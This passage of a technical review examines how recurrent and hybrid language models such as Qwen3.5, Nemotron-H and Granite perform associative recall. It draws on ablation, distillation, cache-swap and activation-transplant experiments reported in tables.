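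All these models were trained without the convolution from the start, which shows whether a model can learn without it but not whether a finished model uses it. Results also vary between studies, since Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Mamba recalled almost perfectly without a convolution.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution separately from the rest of the design. They trained one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers, and added or removed a four-token convolution. These are the accuracies with 32 pairs in the prompt:

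| Design | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

Gated DeltaNet beats Mamba-2 in recall by 37 points when neither has the convolution and by 39 when both do. Mamba-2 scores higher, at 59.2% against 51.8%, when it has the convolution it normally includes and Gated DeltaNet has none. That advantage therefore comes entirely from the convolution, which an implicit map of Mamba-2's recurrence leaves out.

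The size of the convolution's effect depends on training. With a higher learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without the convolution and 99.9% with it, so the gap shrank from about 47 points to 13. Without the convolution, Mamba-2 never exceeded 17.2% at any of the three learning rates tried. These models are tiny, and every design solved the task when the vectors were four times as long, so the figures can't be applied to large models.

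Chance also affects experiments that retrain a model after removing a part. In a harder test, a two-layer Gated DeltaNet with the convolution had to find one of four pairs after a long stretch of distracting tokens. It learned this with only one of ten random seeds under one training scheme, but with seven of ten when the distance grew gradually during training. A single failed run without some component is therefore weak evidence that retrieval needs it. Boesch and Wee have stronger evidence for the convolution, because in a variant where the distractors reused the same keys, nine of ten runs succeeded with it and none of ten succeeded without it.

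### Keeping only the heads that retrieve

Ablation tests whether the model fails without a part. The opposite test keeps the located parts and removes the rest, as Bick and colleagues did when they pruned Llama's last layers down to a gather head and an aggregate head. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, allows a more complete version of this second test because the researcher can replace the other heads instead of just deleting them.

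*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* applies this to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads. The researchers removed each of its 512 heads in turn and ranked them by the drop in accuracy on a key-value task. They kept the top heads as softmax attention, replaced all the others with recurrent heads similar to Mamba-2's, and trained the result to imitate the original. The last two columns give average scores as a share of the original model's:

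| Attention heads kept | Accuracy on the key-value task | Retrieval-heavy tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 49.2% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.3% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 101.3% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 101.9% |

Ten heads, 2% of the total, are enough to recover most of the retrieval performance, while the knowledge scores hardly depend on attention. The researchers then ablated the 20-head hybrid one head at a time. Removing a single head brought accuracy on the key-value task below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads, but for only 5 of the 492 converted heads.

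A few attention heads can support nearly all of this model's retrieval, but this doesn't prove that they did all of it in the original. The converted heads were trained further and could have learned to compensate for whatever was missing. They also still contribute to retrieval, since cutting their recurrent state size from 64 to 8 with 20 attention heads in place lowered the retrieval-heavy score from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original model's, and cutting it to 4 lowered the score to 81.0%.

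The 20 heads don't identify a single retrieval layer either. Layers 0, 8 and 10 have three each, layers 4, 5 and 7 have two each, and layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11 have one each. A head in layer 0 works directly on the token embeddings, so it may prepare something later heads need instead of retrieving the answer. The ablation that produced the ranking can't distinguish between these roles.

The same work also tested hybrids that keep four whole attention layers, or 128 heads, at regular intervals. Counting how many of the top 20 heads fall in each set gives a check on the ranking:

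| Attention layers kept | Top-20 heads in those layers | Retrieval-heavy tests, share of original |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 4 | 98.3% |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 8 | 97.8% |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 8 | 96.3% |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 4 | 92.9% |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 4 | 89.3% |

The best set contains only four of the top 20 heads, and two of its layers contain none. The top two sets both include layer 10, so the three heads there may be especially important, but the third set does nearly as well without them. The most likely explanation is that training can rebuild the lookup in whichever attention heads are available. A successful distilled model is therefore good evidence that its heads are sufficient, but much weaker evidence that the original model used the same ones.

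The ranking is also based on only one artificial task, and the researchers tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They note that lookups with several steps may depend on heads that this task doesn't reveal.

### Adding layers back

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, reverse the usual order. They begin with a model that has no softmax attention and measure what each layer adds:

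1. Convert every attention layer to a linear one, here Gated DeltaNet, and train the result to imitate the original model.
2. Restore one original softmax layer, train briefly again, and measure how far the predictions still are from the original's. Repeat this for each layer.
3. Keep the layers that bring the predictions closest.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives word w the probability $p_w$ and the student gives it $q_w$, the divergence is

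$$\sum_w p_w \ln \frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

This measure is zero when the two agree exactly. The researchers measure it on ordinary text, not on a retrieval task, but it still favours layers that retrieve because linear layers handle most other things well. A converted model with a single softmax layer nearly matched the original on commonsense questions, but its score on RULER, a set of long-text tests, kept rising as it gained more softmax layers.

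They compared this method with several others, each choosing a quarter of the layers to keep as softmax. These are the final models' scores on RULER, where 1 is perfect:

| Method of choosing layers | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.461 | 0.690 |
| Ablation, measured on associative recall | 0.590 | 0.639 |
| Ablation, measured by perplexity | 0.501 | 0.510 |
| KL divergence, converting layers of the full model | 0.495 | 0.826 |
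| KL divergence, restoring layers to the all-linear model | 0.754 | 0.863 |

For Qwen, ranking layers by ablation on a recall task worked less well than spacing them evenly. The last two rows use the same measure and differ only in the starting point, but restoring layers worked better in both models and far better in Llama.

Compensation by other layers would explain this. When a researcher converts one layer of a full transformer to linear attention, the remaining softmax layers can take over its lookups, so an important layer may look dispensable. When a softmax layer is added to the all-linear model, no other softmax layer can do its lookups. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they conclude that the most useful layer to add is a more reliable signal than the least harmful one to remove.

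Restoring layers one at a time has the opposite weakness. If a lookup needs softmax attention in two layers at once, restoring either one alone won't help much, and both will rank low. Ablation would identify both layers, since removing either one breaks the lookup. Running both tests therefore covers more cases than running either alone.

The chosen layers also depend on which recurrent design replaces the others. When the researchers repeated the selection with gated linear attention, a simpler design than Gated DeltaNet, the two selections shared about seven of nine layers in Llama and six of nine in Qwen. A Qwen student with gated linear attention scored 0.692 with the layers chosen using that design, but 0.841 with those chosen using Gated DeltaNet. The ranking measures how much a layer adds beyond what a particular recurrent layer can do in its place, so a layer that retrieves may rank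 low because its replacement can do the same lookup.

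## Hybrid models: which layers look up and which prepare the query

In a hybrid model, the softmax-attention layers mostly perform the last step of a lookup, but some recurrent layers determine what attention looks for, and in some hybrids a few recurrent layers look things up themselves. A simpler description, which omits these roles of the recurrent layers, is that attention layers retrieve and recurrent layers carry information forward. Ai2, a research institute that releases open language models, describes its own hybrid in roughly these simpler terms, with recurrent layers good at keeping track of things that change through a text.

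### Retrieval without attention

Michalak and Abreu ran the needle test on two sizes of RecurrentGemma and on Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. When they zeroed every attention head while the models generated their answers, all three scored 0%. Giving the models the text and the question twice, which can help purely recurrent models, made no difference. Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with only the 15% of its heads that had the lowest row entropy. Its MMLU score fell by six points with those heads, compared with about 42 points with no attention.

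They also edited the attention maps of the smaller RecurrentGemma while it was answering. With unedited maps, the model scored 50.3%. Erasing the weights on the planted sentence lowered the score to 3.7%, and erasing all the other weights raised it to 85.7%. When they kept only the planted sentence's weights but replaced each with their average, the sentence's total weight stayed the same, but the score fell to 3.7% again. In the original maps, the largest weight was on the word the model had to write next, and averaging removed that peak. A high target mass on a passage therefore doesn't show that a head can copy from it.

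Michalak and Abreu's ablation shows that attention is necessary for retrieval, though they acknowledge that it also disturbs the layers that follow. It does not establish their conclusion that only attention contributes to retrieval. By the same test, recurrent layers are also necessary. *Who Asks, Who Answers* removed only the first recurrent layer from several hybrids, leaving every softmax layer intact, and accuracy on a key-value task fell to 5% or less.

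### Swapping the two memories

It is also possible to separate the two kinds of memory without removing any layer, as Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, do. They run a model on a context and save its attention cache and its recurrent state. The model then reads a question with only one of the two restored and the other empty. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

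| Task | Both memories | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the value of a key | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Answer in the language the context asked for | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Keep the persona the context described | 69% | 14% | 49% |

Exact lookups need the attention cache, while the language and style of the answer depend mainly on the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, eight other hybrids also failed at lookups, except that the largest Falcon-H1 model scored 2% on list positions. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, likewise find that recurrent layers carry task information. They found that both attention and Mamba layers contain function vectors, which are activations that make a model perform the task its examples demonstrate.

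However, a model normally updates both memories at every token, so a failure with one memory empty might come from the mismatch between them. The cache swap controls for this by filling both memories from real text. Suppose context A contains an instruction to answer in French and pairs "river" with "copper", while context B contains an instruction to answer in German and pairs "river" with "glass". The model receives A's attention cache and B's recurrent state, then a question about "river". Qwen3.5-4B always gave A's value in B's language, which here would be "copper" in a German sentence. In all nine hybrids, the value followed the attention cache essentially every time, and the language followed the recurrent state in at least 71% of cases.

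Afendulev and colleagues also warn of a software problem that could produce a false result. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the question arrives as a block of several tokens. The model then has no context, and its failure looks like evidence that the state holds nothing. The researchers therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's output. In one model it initially had no effect, so they fed in the question one token at a time.

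The swap shows which memory determines the answer when the two hold different values. The recurrent layers may still contribute to the lookup, because they process the question normally in every condition and could turn it into a query that attention can match.

### The block that builds the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* tests for this in Qwen3.5-9B. The model's 32 layers form eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax layer. Each prompt contains eight pairs such as "mango=wood", a request for the value of one key, and the start of the reply, "The value of mango is".

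To find out where the lookup finishes, the researchers cut the model off after each layer in turn and read out its prediction. Its predictions were no better than guessing until they kept layer 19, the fifth softmax layer, which they call the reader. The model's advantage over guessing then jumped to 67% of the full model's.

They then tested each block of three recurrent layers by removing its mixing outputs and, separately, by a transplant, which is an interchange intervention at the last position only. The transplanted outputs came from a prompt with the same dictionary but a question about a different key. If the block's output determines what the model retrieves, the model should now answer the other question. Two blocks stood out:

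| Recurrent block | Accuracy after removal | Layer 19's attention to the right pair after removal | Answers redirected by a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 100% | 0.83 | – |
| Layers 0–2 | 1% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Layers 16–18 | 100% | 0.06 | 99% |

Transplanting the output of layers 16 to 18 also redirected 97% of answers in one other prompt format and 98% in another. Transplanting any other block had no effect.

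Removing layers 16 to 18 stops layer 19's map from pointing to the right pair, but every answer is still correct because the softmax layers at 23 and 27 compensate. The recurrent blocks after layer 19 carry a weaker signal of which key the question is about, and this signal is strong enough when nothing overrides it. However, the right answer's lead over an alternative fell by half, from 23.8 to 11.6, in the logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities).

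Layers 16 to 18 affect layer 19 mainly by building its query, rather than by changing the keys it searches. To separate the two effects, the researchers recomputed layer 19's attention with the query from one run and the keys from another, where one run was normal and the other left out layers 16 to 18. With normal keys and a query from the run without those layers, layer 19 picked the right pair in only about half of the prompts. With a normal query and keys from the run without those layers, it picked the right pair every time.

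The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying only that state from the other prompt, just before the last token, redirected 99% of answers, while copying the block's input at the last token redirected none. These layers therefore already hold the identity of the key the question asked for by the time the model reaches the last token.

The researchers replaced the first block, layers 0 to 2, with a linear function that acts on each token separately, fitted to imitate the original. Retrieval stayed at 100%, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The lookup therefore needs only the form these layers give each token's vector, which later layers were trained to use, and not any information they move between positions. *Who Asks, Who Answers* compares this block to the gather heads that Bick and colleagues found, but a gather head has to combine several tokens,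 which the linear replacement can't do. A later layer must be linking each key to its value, and these experiments don't identify which one.

### Smaller and larger models

How much a model depends on its query-building blocks varies widely within the Qwen3.5 family. These figures are averages over the three prompt formats:

| Model | Query-building blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by a transplant |
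|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

The two smallest models have little redundancy. Size isn't the only factor, since the 35-billion-parameter model also loses most of its accuracy. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer because each block guides a different set of readers, so redirecting it required transplanting several blocks at once.

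In Qwen3.5-4B, the readers are layers 19, 23 and 27, all in the upper half of the network. This agrees with a separate result from Afendulev and colleagues, who found that the same model could no longer retrieve when they kept the attention cache only in the lower half of its attention layers.

IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids, which use Mamba-2, have the same arrangement. The 7-billion-parameter version has two readers, layers 25 and 35. Transplanting the block before layer 25 moved 80% of that layer's attention to the other prompt's pair, but changed the answer in only 3% to 6% of cases, because layer 35 still had the original query. Anyone looking only at layer 25's map would have predicted the wrong answer. Transplanting the blocks before both readers redirected 90% to 100% of answers.

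The blocks can work in a different model. The researchers replaced both of Granite's query-building blocks with the one from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Granite scored 94%, compared with 0% with no replacement and at most 18% with simpler substitutes. The exchange worked less well in the other direction. Qwen scored 46% with Granite's blocks and the layers after 19 cut off, compared with 35% with no block and 75% with its own. A Gated DeltaNet block can evidently do the job of a Mamba-2 block, but not every pair of models splits the computation the same way.

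### A key, a row or an answer

In these transplants, both prompts have the same dictionary in the same order, so the block's output could mean "find mango" or "take the fourth pair" and lead to the same answer. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) designed prompts that distinguish these possibilities.

Their questions take two steps. From "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the office", the model must say where the ball is, so it has to work out the key, Alice, before it can use it. The researchers copy the vector at the last position of this prompt, the donor, into the same layer of a second prompt, the recipient. The recipient's facts send each possible kind of information to a different place:

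| What the copied vector carries | Relevant fact | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | The donor places Alice in the office | Office |
| The key, Alice | The recipient places Alice in the garden | Garden |
| The row of the donor's fact, 14 | Row 14 of the recipient places Bob in the kitchen | Kitchen |
| None of these | The recipient places Carol in the hall | Hall |

The hall serves as a baseline. A transplant can raise or lower the scores of all the places together, so the researchers subtracted the change in the hall's score from the change in each other place's score. Most of their experiments used the same design with arbitrary codes and numbers, and each prompt contained 17 facts.

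In Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, the effect of the key grew with depth and peaked at the input to layer 40, the last of the model's four attention layers. A transplant there multiplied the odds of the key's answer against the baseline by about 3.1 and those of the row's answer by about 1.4, so the vector carries mainly the key, with some information about the row. One layer later, the same transplant favoured the donor's finished answer instead, because layer 40 had used the key to fetch it.

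In all twelve models the researchers profiled, including ordinary transformers, the key's effect peaked at the input to the layer that made the largest step towards the answer. But the key didn't always control the output. When the key and the row pointed to different facts in Nemotron-H, the key's answer ranked first among seven candidates in 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. Transplants in Qwen3.5-9B were far more decisive, but that task had only one step, and the key and the row always agreed.

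Kale and colleagues measured attention's contribution by adding up every step towards the answer across Nemotron-H's layers. The four attention layers contributed 95% of the total on the task with codes, although the model also has 24 recurrent layers. On a version with people and places, attention's share fell to 86%, and the recurrent layers after layer 40 contributed 9%.

Recurrent layers carry the key to layer 40. The researchers replaced the last-position outputs of layers 28, 33 and 39 with those from a run in which the key was Bob. The lookup for Alice fell to 10% of its normal strength, while the same replacement in three other recurrent layers left it at 72%. However, the lookup for Bob reached only 31% of its normal strength, and replacing the outputs of the other three layers brought it to nearly as much, 26%. Layers 28, 33 and 39 are therefore important for finding Alice, but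 the key seems to be spread over more layers. In a small Granite hybrid, replacing the output of layer 24 alone reduced the original lookup to 18%.

Attention then reads with only a few heads. Injecting the changes in eight of layer 40's 32 heads reproduced almost the whole effect, and holding all 32 at their original outputs removed it. A newer model, Nemotron 3 Nano, reads the key twice, at layers 33 and 42, and recurrent layer 37 helps restore the key between these readings. With the earlier key already suppressed, replacing layer 37's output removed 64% of the remaining lookup at layer 42.

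### Lookups after the last attention layer

Five Mamba-2 layers follow layer 40 in Nemotron-H-8B. No attention layer comes after them, but each has a recurrent state built from the whole prompt. Kale and colleagues replaced only these states to test whether the five layers look anything up.

In the test prompt, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. The replacement states come from two other prompts, both with a question about Carol's cup. In the first, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. The second swaps their locations but is otherwise identical. If the late layers look up Alice in their state, the state from the second prompt should make "kitchen" more likely than the state from the first does.

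It did so in four of seven hybrids:

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Change in the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | × 1.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | None |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | None |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | None |

Two controls support reading this as content-based retrieval. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H-8B by a factor of only 1.06. The researchers also moved the facts to different rows, so that Alice's key and her old row led to different places. The place stored under her key gained 1.9 times as much as the place in her old row.

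The effect on the final answer is small, because attention has usually given one answer a large lead by then. If "garden" leads "kitchen" by 20 to 1, cutting that lead by a factor of 2.7 still leaves it ahead by about 7 to 1. The exchange lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. It had more influence when the researchers skipped layer 40's update at the last position. The share of prompts in which "kitchen" replaced "garden" as the top answer then rose by 22 percentage points.

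It is not clear why only some hybrids do this. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is a pruned and retrained version of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, yet only the smaller model shows the effect. The effect also depends on the kind of value, since Nemotron-H-8B's late layers look up places but barely look up numbers, even when each number is a single token.

### Is the recurrent state an addressable memory?

Afendulev and colleagues say that the recurrent state doesn't work as an addressable memory, from which a model can fetch a particular item by its key. Kale and colleagues say that later layers can query the state. Most of their results are compatible, even though these conclusions conflict.

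One reason is the choice of models. Two of Michalak and Abreu's three models were RecurrentGemma models, whose state is a list of numbers that the layer updates one by one, without storing values under keys. A query has nothing to match in that state, so these models were poor candidates for such a lookup. Afendulev and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3.5, which ends with a softmax layer, and Falcon-H1, which runs attention and recurrence side by side in every layer. Kale and colleagues found the effect in recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and neither of these models has such layers.

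The measures also differ in sensitivity. The cache swap records which value the model gives, and a shift in the odds by a factor of two or three would rarely change that value when the attention cache strongly supports it. The model can therefore give the attention cache's value essentially every time even if the recurrent state has some influence.

The interventions remove different amounts of the lookup. Zeroing all attention heads or emptying the attention cache also removes whatever attention contributed to the query, while Kale and colleagues leave the earlier attention layers working. In all five hybrids with separate attention and recurrent layers, a simple classifier's ability to read the key from the last position improved most across an attention layer. The late recurrent layers may need a key that attention helped to produce, which could explain why Jamba scored 0% without attention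 even though its last four mixing layers are recurrent.

Even by itself, the recurrent state holds some information about individual words. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a list of words and asked whether a particular word was on it. With only the recurrent state, the model answered yes for 98% of the words on the list and 10% of unrelated words. But it also answered yes for 87% of related words that were not on the list, such as "sleep" after a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream". The state evidently records the list's topic more reliably than its exact words.

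The evidence best supports the limited claim that some hybrids can fetch an item from the recurrent state by key, but that the fetched item rarely determines the answer while attention is working. With the recurrent state alone, hybrids failed at essentially every exact lookup. Purely recurrent models can do some exact lookups, so hybrids probably learn to rely on attention for them.

### How far placement determines the location

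Even if attention does most of the retrieval in a hybrid model, an attention layer in the wrong place doesn't automatically become a retrieval layer. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* compares 340-million-parameter hybrids trained with attention layers in different places. Placement determined whether a hybrid could recall at all, but hardly changed its scores on standard language-modelling tests. In the hybrids that could recall, the answer abruptly became readable at the last position at a particular depth. The others had no such jump.

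In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer models on associative recall and measured how accurately a classifier could read the answer after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply at the first attention layer in every model, even in a pure transformer, where all the layers have the same design. Long runs of recurrent layers sometimes also raised it, but more gradually. Models did better with all their attention layers before the recurrent layers than with the reverse order.

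That last result seems to contradict the finding that recurrent layers prepare the query before attention reads. The difference probably arises because the attention layers in these models can attend to only a limited window of recent tokens. Suppose a prompt gives 999 values, then the index of the one to report, and then a long stretch of filler. An attention layer can fetch the value as soon as the index appears, and a later recurrent layer then has to carry only that value to the end, which takes 10 bits if there are 1,024 possible values. If the recurrent layer comes first, the list is outside the attention layer's window by the end of the prompt. The recurrent state must then hold all 999 values until the index appears, which takes about 10,000 bits.

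Cooper and colleagues prove that this kind of gap exists and also find it in trained models. In four-layer models on a related task, all 11 layer orders with attention somewhere before a recurrent layer scored 100%, while the other five scored between 12.5% and 87%. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H can attend to the whole prompt, so they don't need to fetch a value before it leaves the window.

In large pretrained hybrids, the placement of attention layers only partly explains where retrieval happens. Qwen3.5-9B has four softmax layers before layer 19, but its answer can't be read out after any of them. In the twelve models that Kale and colleagues profiled, most of the progress from key to answer took place between about 50% and 90% of the way through the network. RecurrentGemma-9B has 12 attention layers, but the two in its active range accounted for nearly all of this progress. Training seems to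 concentrate retrieval in a certain range of depths, and placement limits which layers in that range can retrieve. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What maps of the attention layers would miss

Layer 19's map in Qwen3.5-9B shows the lookup clearly, with 83% of the weight on the right pair, but it doesn't show that layers 16 to 18 determined which pair that would be. Adding the implicit maps of those three layers might not make their role obvious. Because "mango" comes just before the end of the prompt, the weight in the last rows of those maps could be almost entirely near the diagonal. A search for far-reaching maps would then discard the three layers, even though their output determines what the model retrieves. It would discard the step back in the induction mechanism for the same reason.

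Testing the recurrent layers one at a time would also have missed them. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any single layer of the block redirected no answers, while transplanting all three redirected 99%. In the smallest Granite model, transplanting layer 23 alone redirected 93%. Because the number of layers involved varies between models, researchers need to test groups of neighbouring layers as well as single ones.

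The lookups after the last attention layer don't appear in any attention map. An implicit map could reveal them, because Kale and colleagues read a Mamba-2 state with the same formula that gives a row of that map. If the late layers of Nemotron-H-8B look up Alice, their last rows should have some weight at or just after the fact about her.

Even within the attention layers, attention maps can miss some of the heads involved in retrieval. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* traced the jump in its small hybrids, and in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid, to a small set of attention heads. The researchers found some of these heads only by measuring how much each one added to the correct answer's score.
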